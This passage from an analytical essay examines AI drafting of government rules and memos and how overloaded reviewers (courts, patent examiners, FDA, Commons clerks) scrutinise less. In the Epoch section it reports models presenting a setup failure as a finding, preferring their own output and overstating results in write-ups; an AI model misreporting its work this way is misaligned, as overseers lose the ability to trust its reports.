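The best-documented federal plan is at the US Department of Transportation, which regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from department records and interviews with six staffers, that officials planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini model. At a demonstration in December, the presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the work and staff could do the rest.

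Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later set a target of 30 days to get from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review. Writing a complex rule can take months or years. Zerzan said it "shouldn't take you more than 20 minutes" to get a draft out of Gemini. According to notes of the meeting, he also said that the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, and "We're flooding the zone."

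"Good enough" is a sensible standard for a rule that updates a form or corrects a date, but it is harder to defend for the department's safety rules, because a mistake in those could lead to injuries or deaths, according to staffers who spoke to ProPublica.

In the demonstration, the presenter took a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One staffer recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part with legal force. The rest of such a notice is mostly a preamble, where the agency explains the proposal and gives its reasons. The presenter reportedly called most preamble text "word salad", but the Supreme Court suspended the EPA's ozone plan over a gap in the agency's reasons.

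The 80% to 90% figure also leaves out the time staff spend checking the draft. Suppose a rule used to take 100 hours to write, and Gemini now does 85 hours of that work, leaving 15 for staff. If staff need 30 hours to check Gemini's part, the rule takes 45 hours and the department saves more than half the time. If checking takes more than 85 hours, it would have been quicker to write the rule by hand.

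Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, expects checking an AI-drafted rule to take longer than writing one without AI. The memo gives no timings, and it was written for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. Skerry reasons that people would have to verify every item the model relied on and also look for important evidence it missed. Finding missing evidence is harder, because software can help confirm that a cited study exists, but someone who didn't do the research has little idea what it left out. An expert who already knows the literature could find the gaps fairly quickly.

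The department has fewer of those experts than it did. ProPublica found that it had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, after President Trump returned to office. So it was losing people who could review text while it planned to produce more.

### What the department has issued since

ProPublica identified one rule that the department had drafted with AI, a Federal Aviation Administration rule that was still unpublished in January. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any later rule was first drafted with AI, and Atkinson and O'Bryan tested only Federal Register documents that mentioned AI. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for AI rule-writing. Two of the administration's technology officials were sceptical, and one thought the claim was "very much a marketing thing".

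The U.S. Department of Transportation's October 2025 strategy, *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, lists "AI-assisted rulemaking" among the ways to give innovators a faster path to market. It describes using AI to analyse technical data and public feedback, which is more modest than having it write the rule.

In an AI policy order, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate any AI results used for a final action document. This is a real safeguard if the employee has the time and knowledge to do it, but the requirement doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. Nor does the secretary's signature on the order guarantee that someone read the whole document, since the header is dated August 2026 but the effective date is given as "JULY XX, 2026".

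The same policy has the department delete AI prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must save elsewhere anything that counts as an official record. A lawsuit over the rule could come years later, and if staff misjudged what counts, nobody will be able to find out what an official asked the model for or changed in its answer.

Other agencies have mostly reported using AI to sort public comments, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg article. Former officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn rules associated with AI, because agencies must show reasoned decision-making and people generally cannot understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech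 Institute similarly argued that relying too heavily on AI to deregulate could bring more judicial scrutiny instead of more repeals.

These predictions probably apply to some uses of AI much more than others. Judges normally review an agency's published reasons and evidence, not how a staffer came up with a sentence. If an employee can defend every step of the published argument, it may not matter much that Gemini wrote the first version. The department would be in more trouble if it had relied on a model to weigh the evidence and no employee could explain the result.

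### Using AI to shorten the rulebook

Most of the rules the department produces by "flooding the zone" may be repeals. The Reason Foundation counted 133 newly announced rulemaking projects in the department's spring 2025 agenda, of which the department classed 119 as deregulatory. An agency normally has to propose a repeal, take comments on it and explain it, just as it does for a new rule. AI drafting can therefore give the public and the courts more text to scrutinise even as the law gets shorter.

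Other parts of the federal government have had the same idea. A leaked 2025 presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, called for using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. It described a program that "automatically drafts all submission documents for attorneys to edit", according to ProPublica. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has since reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents.

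Virginia has gone further than most states. In July 2025 its governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use a platform from Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded that year, aiming to cut regulation by a third. According to McQue in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, the platform scans regulations and guidance documents for ways to streamline them. Vulcan says the platform can also propose new wording with supporting citations. In a comment under the article, Vulcan's chief executive called its description of the company very inaccurate and denied working with two other clients named in the article, but didn't mention Virginia.

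Finding duplicate or obsolete requirements in existing rules is a better use for a language model than writing a safety rule from a few keywords. Few people want to read thousands of pages looking for them, and an official can check each suggestion against the text it refers to. AI may also find cuts that no one would otherwise have had time to look for.

Officials still need to scrutinize the suggestions. If a platform recommended dropping 3,000 of a state's 9,000 requirements, spending 20 minutes on each recommendation would take 1,000 hours, more than half a working year for one person. If 2% of the recommended cuts would remove a protection that people rely on, reviewers who caught 80% of those 60 cuts would still let 12 through.

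A mistaken repeal can also go unnoticed for longer than a mistake in a new rule. A business that can't work out how to comply with a new requirement will complain to the agency, but if the state drops an inspection by mistake, there may be nothing to complain about until something breaks.

A one-third target also measures quantity. An agency could meet it by merging requirements and tightening sentences, which would save readers some time but leave businesses with the same work. It could also drop one requirement that costs firms millions and barely change the total.

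### Memos and briefings

Officials write many more memos and briefings than rules, and some proper trials have tested AI for this kind of work. In the last three months of 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants access to Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. Participants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. Nobody timed them, and people who like a new tool may overestimate how much it helps.

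The UK Department for Business and Trade evaluated 1,000 Copilot licences over the same months and observed some staff doing set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than non-users, although the time saved on emails was tiny. They made slides faster but worse, and analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The evaluators did not find robust evidence that the time savings made the department more productive. Measuring productivity wasn't a main aim of the evaluation, so this is only weak evidence of no gain.

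The two trials make it plausible that Copilot saves writers time on at least some documents. But both followed the people using Copilot, so they can't show whether colleagues spent more or less time reading what those people wrote. Suppose a writer saves S minutes on a briefing, the draft comes out p pages longer than it would have been, and n people each read it at m minutes a page. The time saved overall is

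S − n × p × m

If Copilot saves the writer 26 minutes and ten people each read the briefing at two minutes a page, the office loses time once the briefing grows by more than 1.3 pages. Two extra pages would take the readers another 40 minutes in total. If the writer uses Copilot to cut two pages instead, the readers save 40 minutes and the office saves 66.

The trade-off between writing time and reading time is worse for documents with many readers. A writer who saves a week on a proposed rule could easily add more than a week to its readers' combined work, because every company and campaign group with an interest in the rule has to read the extra pages.

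### Finding the main point

Readers save the most time when the writer picks out the few facts they need. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested how well models do this on its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee's work. One of the failures is a warning for anyone who commissions briefings. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A civil servant would make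 the same mistake by telling a minister that a fifth of applicants had refused to answer a question, when the online form had cut them off.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings and tended to stick with their first attempts.

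The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. If an office has a model review its AI drafts, the model may therefore favor a draft for reasons other than its quality.

An employee may need more than 18% of the usual time to finish a draft that scores 82%, because someone has to work out which parts fall short, and most of the draft may need rewriting if its main point is wrong. Epoch's tasks are also only a rough guide to government work. A minister may want less originality than a research group does, and a minister's briefing often depends on political knowledge that isn't written down.

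Tests in academic research show a similar pattern. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed studies better than a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Few memos need to meet such a high standard. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a more worrying result for readers. Models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the models overstated their results in their write-ups. An official who read only the summary of such a document would be misled.

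### What better models can fix

Some of these problems will probably go away, or already have. Mollick (2026) used Fable 5.2 and concluded in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Invented citations and a proposed rule that omitted the rule itself may therefore reflect the limits of the models available in 2025 more than those of current ones. Epoch dropped a basic chart task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

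Models may also get better at picking out key findings. The top score rose from 65% to 82% within about a month, if the two rounds are comparable. I expect slower progress on facts a model can't look up, such as which concession a minister has already ruled out.

Other problems come from the instructions people give. In 2025, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities fell under the diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate. They told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters, Government Executive reports. A newer model might classify the grants more accurately, but 120 characters would still leave no room for reasons that anyone could check.

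Better models won't change what managers want, either. A department that is satisfied with "good enough" can use a more accurate model to improve each rule or to issue more rules in the same time. Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, pointed out on the same panel as McFerran that a company loses sales when its products get worse, while a public agency has no sales to lose. Courts and voters can punish an agency for bad rules, but usually only after the rules take effect, and they are even less likely to notice a bad memo.

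Length is easier to deal with. Managers can already limit briefings to two pages, and a model can shorten a draft as easily as it can pad one. But the writer still has to know the subject well enough to tell whether the model kept the right material.

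## What heavier caseloads do to reviewers

Managers can limit a briefing to two pages, but most people who check policy text have little control over how much they receive. The fear that AI drafting will weaken scrutiny depends on how these reviewers respond when they have more to read in the same working hours. The best evidence on this comes from courts, patent examiners and drug regulators, and does not involve AI.

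To isolate the effect of workload on reviewers, researchers look for a change in workload that doesn't alter the quality of the cases they measure. Comparing busy offices with quiet ones isn't enough, because whatever makes an office busy usually changes the cases it gets as well. A court that gets a sudden increase in hopeless appeals will reject a larger share of appeals even if its judges read each one as carefully as before.

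### Appeals courts after a surge of immigration cases

In the US federal system, the losing side in a trial court can appeal to a regional appeals court, called a circuit. Some appeals judges have long suspected that heavy caseloads make them more willing to let trial judges' rulings stand. Huang (2011) found a way to test this in *Lightened Scrutiny*.

In February 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear a backlog of some 56,000 immigration cases. The Justice Department's immigration appeals board let single members decide most cases, often without giving reasons, and roughly doubled its output. People who lost there could appeal directly to a federal circuit court, and many more of them did. Most of these appeals went to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which covers the West Coast. Their caseloads rose by more than 40%, but Congress added no judges.

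Huang studied ordinary civil appeals, such as contract, copyright and civil rights disputes, rather than the immigration appeals. The civil cases came from the trial courts, which the immigration appeals had bypassed, so there was little reason for their quality to change. The share of civil appeals in which the court undid at least part of the trial judge's ruling had averaged about 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth. Three years into the surge, it had fallen by about four percentage points in both, while staying fairly flat in the other circuits. This means that about 40 in every 1,000 civil appeals in the two circuits failed when they would once have succeeded at least in part.

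In an earlier crisis at the Second Circuit, five of the 13 judgeships were vacant by early 1998 because the Senate had not confirmed replacements. Reversals fell as the vacancies built up and recovered sharply after the Senate filled four of the seats. Politics doesn't explain this well, because both the departures and the new appointments increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents.

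Only two courts got the surge, which is too few for a strong statistical comparison, however many cases they heard. Huang also couldn't observe what went on inside the courts. Judges may have read less carefully, but the courts may also have relied more on staff attorneys, heard fewer oral arguments or put off the harder cases. One plausible mechanism is that reversing takes longer than affirming. Judge Ruggero Aldisert warned that some rulings survive because a reversal needs "a time-consuming, researched opinion".

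The courts could cite the same legal standards but apply them less strictly, without announcing a change. Huang found no sign that litigants noticed, since the number of civil appeals continued its earlier gradual trend. An institution can therefore scrutinize less without anyone deciding that it should.

The immigration board's speed also strained the courts that were supposed to check it. *Abandoning Deportation Adjudication* describes immigration adjudicators under extraordinary pressure to rush, even if they must ignore material evidence, and treats judicial review as a counterweight. But each rushed decision can produce another appeal. Huang's results show that some of the harm fell on people with unrelated lawsuits, but not whether judges also reviewed the immigration cases less carefully.

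### Patent examiners with half the time

A US patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious by searching earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and comparing them with what the applicant claims. Examiners spend an average of about 19 hours on an application, including writing to the applicant and answering the reply.

The Patent Office gives examiners fewer hours per application as they move up the pay scale. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at grade 7 to 23.4 at grade 14. For compound tools, one of the simplest, it falls from 19.7 to 10.2. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) uses these promotions to study the effect of having less time. It follows about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications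 and compares each examiner's work at different grades. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group of specialists, so newly promoted examiners should not get easier ones.

As examiners rose from grade 7 to grade 14 and their time per application roughly halved, their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The lower figure comes from estimates that separate the effect of promotion from that of years of experience. The average grant rate was 68%.

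The errors should run in that direction because an application is legally presumed valid, and an examiner has to grant it unless they can state a reason to reject it. Even a weak rejection takes some writing, while an approval requires almost no explanation, so an examiner who runs out of time tends to approve the application.

Consistent with this account, rejections for obviousness fell the most. These take the longest because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents and show that a skilled person would have combined them. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the prior art cited in the patents they granted, a rough sign that they were searching less.

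More patents could mean that examiners had become less fussy. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application and use similar standards. Both foreign offices allowed 44% of the US patents in this group. The rate was seven percentage points lower for patents that examiners granted at grade 14 than for those granted at grade 7. So the additional patents were probably weaker than average, although a foreign rejection doesn't prove that a US patent is invalid.

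The biggest difficulty is that promotion changes supervision as well as time. At the top two steps, examiners gain the right to sign off on some or all decisions without a second examiner's approval, and supervisors may informally relax earlier. Some of the increase in grants could therefore come from weaker supervision. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grants also rose at the lower promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision, and that an examiner who was shirking would have no particular reason to cut back on obviousness rejections. Grant rates also jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down as examiners stayed in the grade. For supervision to explain that pattern, supervisors would have had to relax suddenly and then slowly tighten up again.

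Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would issue roughly 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a grade 7 examiner. They later argued that doubling examination times would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). They extrapolated both figures from what happens when examiners are promoted, and nobody has tried giving the whole office that much time.

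### Drug approvals before a deadline

The evidence on drugs is much more disputed. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, in return for faster reviews. The agency promises to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. No law forces it to meet these deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

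Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported that 14% of drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or got a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the FDA disputed the figures within a day, saying it could not replicate them. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, said the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. If so, approval near the deadline is normal and a poor sign of unusual haste.

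Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others, or about 13 drugs and 11 drugs. With numbers this small, reclassifying a few drugs would change the rates a lot. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11% and 7%.

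The revised numbers are also hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's point, since 88 of 314 drugs is only 28%. The two sides probably counted approvals or deadlines differently.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis with more years of data and more kinds of safety problem. They again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. As a possible explanation, they suggested that reviewers did the main scientific work properly but ran short of time at the end, when they settle the label and the plan for managing the drug's risks.

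Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli then reanalysed the question in *Time Enough for Safety*. They said the data contained several clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables, and that once they dealt with both, the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist and the agency had an interest in that result, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong. For example, a drug with a worrying side effect may take longer to review, which makes it more likely to reach the deadline. It would then have more problems later even if nobody had rushed the review.

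Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided part of this difficulty by studying the calendar dates of approvals instead of the FDA's formal deadlines. Across the US, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than twice what an even spread would give. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved at these times had more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the link was strongest for the drugs regulators had rushed most.

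A drug's chemistry is unrelated to New Year's Eve, so this is better evidence that haste does some harm. It isn't conclusive, because officials still choose which files to finish before the holiday. It also doesn't show that a larger caseload caused the haste. Cohen and colleagues think regulators were rushing to meet internal targets, which could happen in a quiet year as well as a busy one.

I put much more weight on the findings about courts and patents than on the one about FDA deadlines. The first two rest on large numbers of decisions and a clear change in workload or time. The deadline finding has been corrected twice and still depends on whose dataset you trust.

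### Banks that cry wolf

In all these settings, the reviewer has too little time per case. The economist Előd Takáts's paper on money laundering, *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, studies a related problem, in which senders swamp the reviewer because they are afraid of leaving something out. Banks must report their customers' suspicious transactions to the government. Investigators rely on these reports to decide whom to look into, and the government can fine a bank that fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal.

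A simplified version shows how this goes wrong. A bank spends c dollars on filing a report and pays a fine of F if it stays silent about a transaction that proves to be money laundering. If it thinks the chance of laundering is p, and any laundering later comes to light, it will file a report when

p × F > c

so it reports everything with a p above c/F. Raising the fine lowers that threshold.

A hypothetical bank has 10,000 unusual transactions. It puts the chance of money laundering at 50% for 100 of them, 5% for another 900 and 0.2% for the remaining 9,000. Each report costs $500. Investigators have time to look into 100 reports, and all reports look the same to them.

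| Fine | Reports filed | Laundering among the reports | Cases investigators find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $50,000 | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5 |
| $1 million | 10,000 | 113 | 1.1 |

Under the highest fine, the bank reports every criminal transaction, yet the government catches almost none of them. The bank knew which 100 transactions were the most suspicious, but its reports no longer show this when it reports everything. In the limit, investigators learn as little from reports on every transaction as they would from no reports. Fines can also be too low, since this bank would report nothing if the fine were below $1,000.

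Takáts recommended lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a $4,500 fee would undo the effect of raising the fine from $5,000 to $50,000, because the bank would again report only the 100 most suspicious transactions.

He argued that US experience fitted the model. After the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, fines and reports rose while money laundering prosecutions fell. This evidence is suggestive at best, because federal investigators also moved to counterterrorism in those years. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network still received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day.

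Companies that comment on US rules have a similar incentive. As Wagner explains, they can lose a later court case because they left out an objection, while including a weak one takes little more than the time to write it. AI lowers c, the cost of a report. In the formula, cutting c from $500 to $50 has the same effect as multiplying the fine by ten. So a law firm with a good model may file many more objections even if it acts in good faith and the courts haven't changed anything.

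The model depends on the reports looking alike. If banks had to rank their suspicions, investigators could start at the top, and the extra reports would do much less damage. An agency could likewise ask commenters to name their three most important objections, although a company preparing for court would still want the rest on the record.

### Reports that Congress asks for

Legislatures have created a version of this problem for themselves. In 2014, the Washington Post reported that federal agencies and other bodies had to send Congress more than 4,000 reports, many of them every year. Some of these requirements come from laws whose sponsors left Congress long ago.

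Nobody counts how many of these reports anyone reads, and the closest figures come from other institutions. In 2014, World Bank staff checked downloads of the Bank's own policy reports and found that nearly a third had no downloads. Downloads are a poor measure of readership, because people can download a report without reading it, or read a copy they got in print or by email. The finding still suggests that an institution can produce text for years without finding out whether anyone reads it.

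The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that Congress mostly oversees agencies by "fire alarm". Members wait for a company, a campaign group or a constituent to complain instead of checking on the agencies themselves. On this view, a report that no member reads can still be useful if one outside expert reads it and calls a congressional office. The system can handle a lot of text as long as the alarms stay rare and mostly genuine. AI could help outsiders search the reports, but it also makes alarms easier to send, which is the problem Takáts described.

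In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner study how governments choose what to attend to, starting from Simon's point that attention is scarcer than information. A legislature can handle many routine issues at once by dividing them among its committees, but its leaders and the full chamber can take up only a few. Most issues therefore get very little attention until a crisis or a campaign pushes them to the top of the agenda, and then they may get too much.

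They found signs of this in government budgets, which have many tiny changes and a few enormous ones, with fewer in between than a normal distribution would predict. If officials adjusted spending in proportion to new information, most changes would be moderate. Scarce attention could explain this pattern, but so could the fact that several people can block a budget change.

The worked model of missed errors assumed that reading time is spread evenly, which is therefore a bad description of a legislature. If the number of bills tripled, members would probably keep reading the few that their leaders had chosen and give even less attention to the others, rather than give every bill a third of the attention. Whether that does harm depends on how often an important bill is among the others and whether it can become law anyway.

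### Reviewers who cope

Some reviewers adapt. Judge Richard Posner, who had suggested in 1996 that crowded courts were correcting fewer errors, wrote ten years later that they had absorbed the extra cases "relatively painlessly". They had cut back on oral argument and published opinions, and made changes in technology and personnel. Posner did not have the impression that quality had fallen. Huang's figures suggest that these changes affected the results of cases, but they can't show that the results got worse.

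Overloaded appeals courts may be right to reverse less often. The usual reason to trust an appeals court over a trial judge is that it has more time to think. If it loses that time, it might do better to leave doubtful rulings alone. Huang points out that forcing an overloaded court to review more closely could introduce errors instead of correcting them. This argument is weaker for patents, because the examiner is the first official to judge the application and has no earlier decision to defer to.

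Experience can also make up for some of the lost time. Among grade 14 examiners with nine or more years in the grade, the grant rate was over five percentage points lower than just after promotion. Frakes and Wasserman think examiners may learn to construct rejections more efficiently. This can help an office facing a single jump in workload, but it helps less if the load rises every year or experienced staff keep leaving.

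Faster review doesn't have to be less careful, either. An agency can start its review earlier, drop steps that add nothing or put more people on a file. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) cites the rapid development and approval of COVID-19 vaccines as an example of what streamlined procedures can do, but accepts that faster approval raises questions about quality and safety. Those vaccines received unusual attention, so they are weak evidence of what happens when all the files speed up at once.

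Extra information sometimes helps. In a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, more than 72% of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies reported using the reports that banks file under anti-money-laundering law. An investigator who already has a suspect can search for the name and may find a report that nobody had opened. A weak report therefore takes up little of anyone's time until someone needs it. Searching works much better for facts about named people than for arguments about a proposed rule, where officials need to find objections they haven't thought of.

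### From courts and patents to policy text

Courts and patent offices must decide every case, whereas a House committee can leave most bills unread. Other institutions fall somewhere in between, and they have different ways to save time:

| Reviewer | Must deal with every item? | Easy way to save time | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appeals court | Yes | Affirm the ruling | A trial judge's error stands |
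| Patent examiner | Yes | Grant the patent | A weak patent issues |
| US agency reading comments | Must consider all and answer the significant ones | Keep the proposal and write a defensive reply | A good objection changes nothing |
| House drafting office | Most requests | Do a lighter legal check | A faulty bill looks finished |
| House committee | No | Let the bill lapse | A good bill dies |
| UK department answering an MP | Nearly all questions | Send a thin answer | The MP learns little |

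The last four rows are predictions, since none of these studies covers policy text. The court and patent results suggest that overloaded reviewers tend to choose whatever takes the least explaining. An agency would find it easier to keep a proposal than to redo its analysis, so a heavy load of comments might make each one less likely to change the rule.

The size of the increase matters too. The two circuits had over 40% more cases, and the patent examiners lost about half their time. Requests to the House drafting office rose by 5.7% while it was also hiring, so these studies give little reason to expect a large loss of scrutiny there unless AI drafts take much longer to check. An agency that usually gets 50 comments on a rule and suddenly gets 50,000 differently worded ones would face a far larger increase than any of the studies covers.

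AI may change the documents as well as their number. Huang could assume that civil appeals were about as strong after the surge as before, and Frakes and Wasserman could rely on random assignment. Neither condition holds when the same tool adds bills and changes how people write them. If a drafting office found fewer errors per bill, its lawyers might be reading less carefully or the drafts might be cleaner. Planting known errors in the documents would show which, and could also show whether a drop in queries, such as the fall in carding in the Commons, reflects lighter checking.

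Heavier caseloads may also reduce scrutiny of work that has nothing to do with AI. Huang found that a flood of immigration appeals led to lighter scrutiny of civil cases. If one controversial proposal brings an agency office 100,000 generated comments, its staff may spend less time on a routine rule about valve inspections that drew 12. A researcher who looked only at the controversial rule could miss this effect, because the office might have handled that rule very carefully. A better study would compare the office's other rules during the flood with similar rules from offices that had no flood, and check how often proposals changed in response to comments.

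## Written questions in the UK House of Commons

House of Commons clerks have counted the written questions that MPs submit and the ones they card, or query with the MP before publication. These counts are the closest thing to a direct record of how policy text is checked under a heavier load. The number of questions almost doubled between late 2024 and late 2025. The share that clerks carded then fell steeply, although the rules stayed the same.

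### From 296 questions a day to 604

The Hansard Society worked out averages from parliamentary data:

| Period | Questions per sitting day |
| --- | --- |
| 2010–24 | 296 |
| July–December 2024 | 317 |
| January–June 2025 | 451 |
| July–December 2025 | 604 |

October 2025 was exceptional, with 777 written questions a day. Sessions that follow a general election don't usually have more questions than others, so there is little reason to expect the numbers to fall later in this Parliament.

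The Commons has had surges in written questions before. Ministers gave just over 200 written answers per sitting day in the 1997 Parliament, and then the number jumped to 363, according to a government response that the House of Commons Procedure Committee published after an inquiry in 2008–09. MPs asked 369 questions a day in 2009–10. The committee thought this was too many and proposed a quota on questions submitted electronically, hoping for "fewer, better questions". The daily number in late 2025 was 64% higher than the level the committee had wanted to reduce.

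Nick Beech, one of the clerks who edit the questions, told the House of Commons Procedure Committee that when he first did the job a decade ago, his manager considered 30 good questions a day a decent contribution. The figure is now 130. Over seven hours, that cuts the time for each question from 14 minutes to just over three. The clerks also prepare the House's daily agenda, which Beech ranks above written questions. Their office received 800 questions on one Monday in spring 2026, and Farrah Bhatti, who runs it, said that 500 or 600 now felt normal.

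### The fall in carding

Beech said the clerks had historically carded 25% of questions. The rate fell to 15% in the 2024–26 session and 6% in the first weeks of the next. He called the drop "a conscious management choice" made in response to higher volumes.

The starting figure of 25% doesn't match the official record. The House of Commons Commission, which oversees the House's administration, gave the rate for each session of the last Parliament in an answer. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, includes that answer in *Written Questions* (2025). The last two rows below are Beech's figures.

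| Session | Questions submitted | Carded | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019–21 | 74,753 | 8,569 | 11.5% |
| 2021–22 | 51,615 | 3,763 | 7.3% |
| 2022–23 | 80,978 | 11,136 | 13.8% |
| 2023–24 | 30,696 | 6,475 | 21.1% |
| 2024–26, up to July 2025 | About 74,300 | 14,175 | 19% |
| 2024–26, whole session | | | 15% |
| 2026–27, first weeks | | | 6% |

The carding rate averaged 12.6% in the last Parliament, and no session reached 25%. Beech may have had an earlier period in mind. In 2021–22, when MPs were asking fewer questions, the rate was nearly as low as it is now, so a low rate can have causes other than a large number of questions.

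The recent fall in the share of questions that clerks carded is still large, from 19% to about 10% and then 6% in about a year. The 10% is an estimate for questions that arrived after mid-July 2025. It assumes that MPs submitted around 130,000 questions in the whole 2024–26 session, which roughly fits the reference numbers on questions that spring.

The number of cards per day may explain more than the rate. At 296 questions a day and a rate of 12.6%, the clerks would have sent about 37 cards a day. In the first half of 2025, the figure was about 86. At 550 questions a day and a rate of 6%, it would be about 33. These figures are rough because some of the counts include questions that MPs later withdrew. The clerks seem to have first tried to keep up their checking by having more than twice as many conversations with MPs, then returned to about their usual number.

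This would also explain why MPs complained about being carded more often while the clerks said they were carding less. By July 2025 the clerks had sent more than twice as many cards as in the whole of the previous session.

### What a card measures

Carding is only a proxy for scrutiny. A card means that a clerk thinks a question may break the House's rules. Clerks don't judge whether a question is worth asking, so pointless questions that follow the rules have always got through.

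The rate can also fall because MPs get better at writing questions. Neil Duncan-Jordan, a Labour MP elected in 2024, told the House of Commons Procedure Committee that the clerks suggested a lot of rewording at first and now rarely do. He didn't know whether he had improved or they had changed. A chatbot that has processed enough published questions could similarly improve a new MP's drafts. Clerks can also fix a question without carding it, by changing the department it goes to or starting it with "whether".

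Some of the cards did little good. Charlie Dewhirst, a Conservative, wanted to ask whether the Attorney General had been involved in negotiations over the Chagos Islands. The clerks asked what basis he had for thinking so, and he told the committee that if he had proof, he wouldn't have needed to ask. By January 2026 the Table Office was applying the rule on factual basis less strictly, according to a summary of its letters by Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that tracks committee papers. If the clerks gave up only queries like this one, scrutiny loses little.

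One anecdote suggests they gave up more than that. John Lamont, a Conservative on the committee, submitted the same question twice. The clerks queried the copy he sent four days before the deadline and accepted the one he sent five minutes before it. When he asked why, he was told the second had probably got through because it came so late. This is a single case, but the wording was identical, so the quality of the question can't explain the difference.

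The Table Office could measure how much it now misses by asking experienced clerks to check a random 200 of the questions MPs submitted in June 2026, including any it carded, from scratch, with 15 minutes for each. If the clerks would query 6%, MPs are writing better questions. If they would query 19%, the office is letting through about 13 in every 100 questions that it used to stop, or roughly 70 a day.

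Those questions then go to a department, where officials take longer to answer a vague one and have to transfer a misdirected one to another ministry. This may be more work than the phone call the clerks avoided.

### Late answers, thin answers and £219

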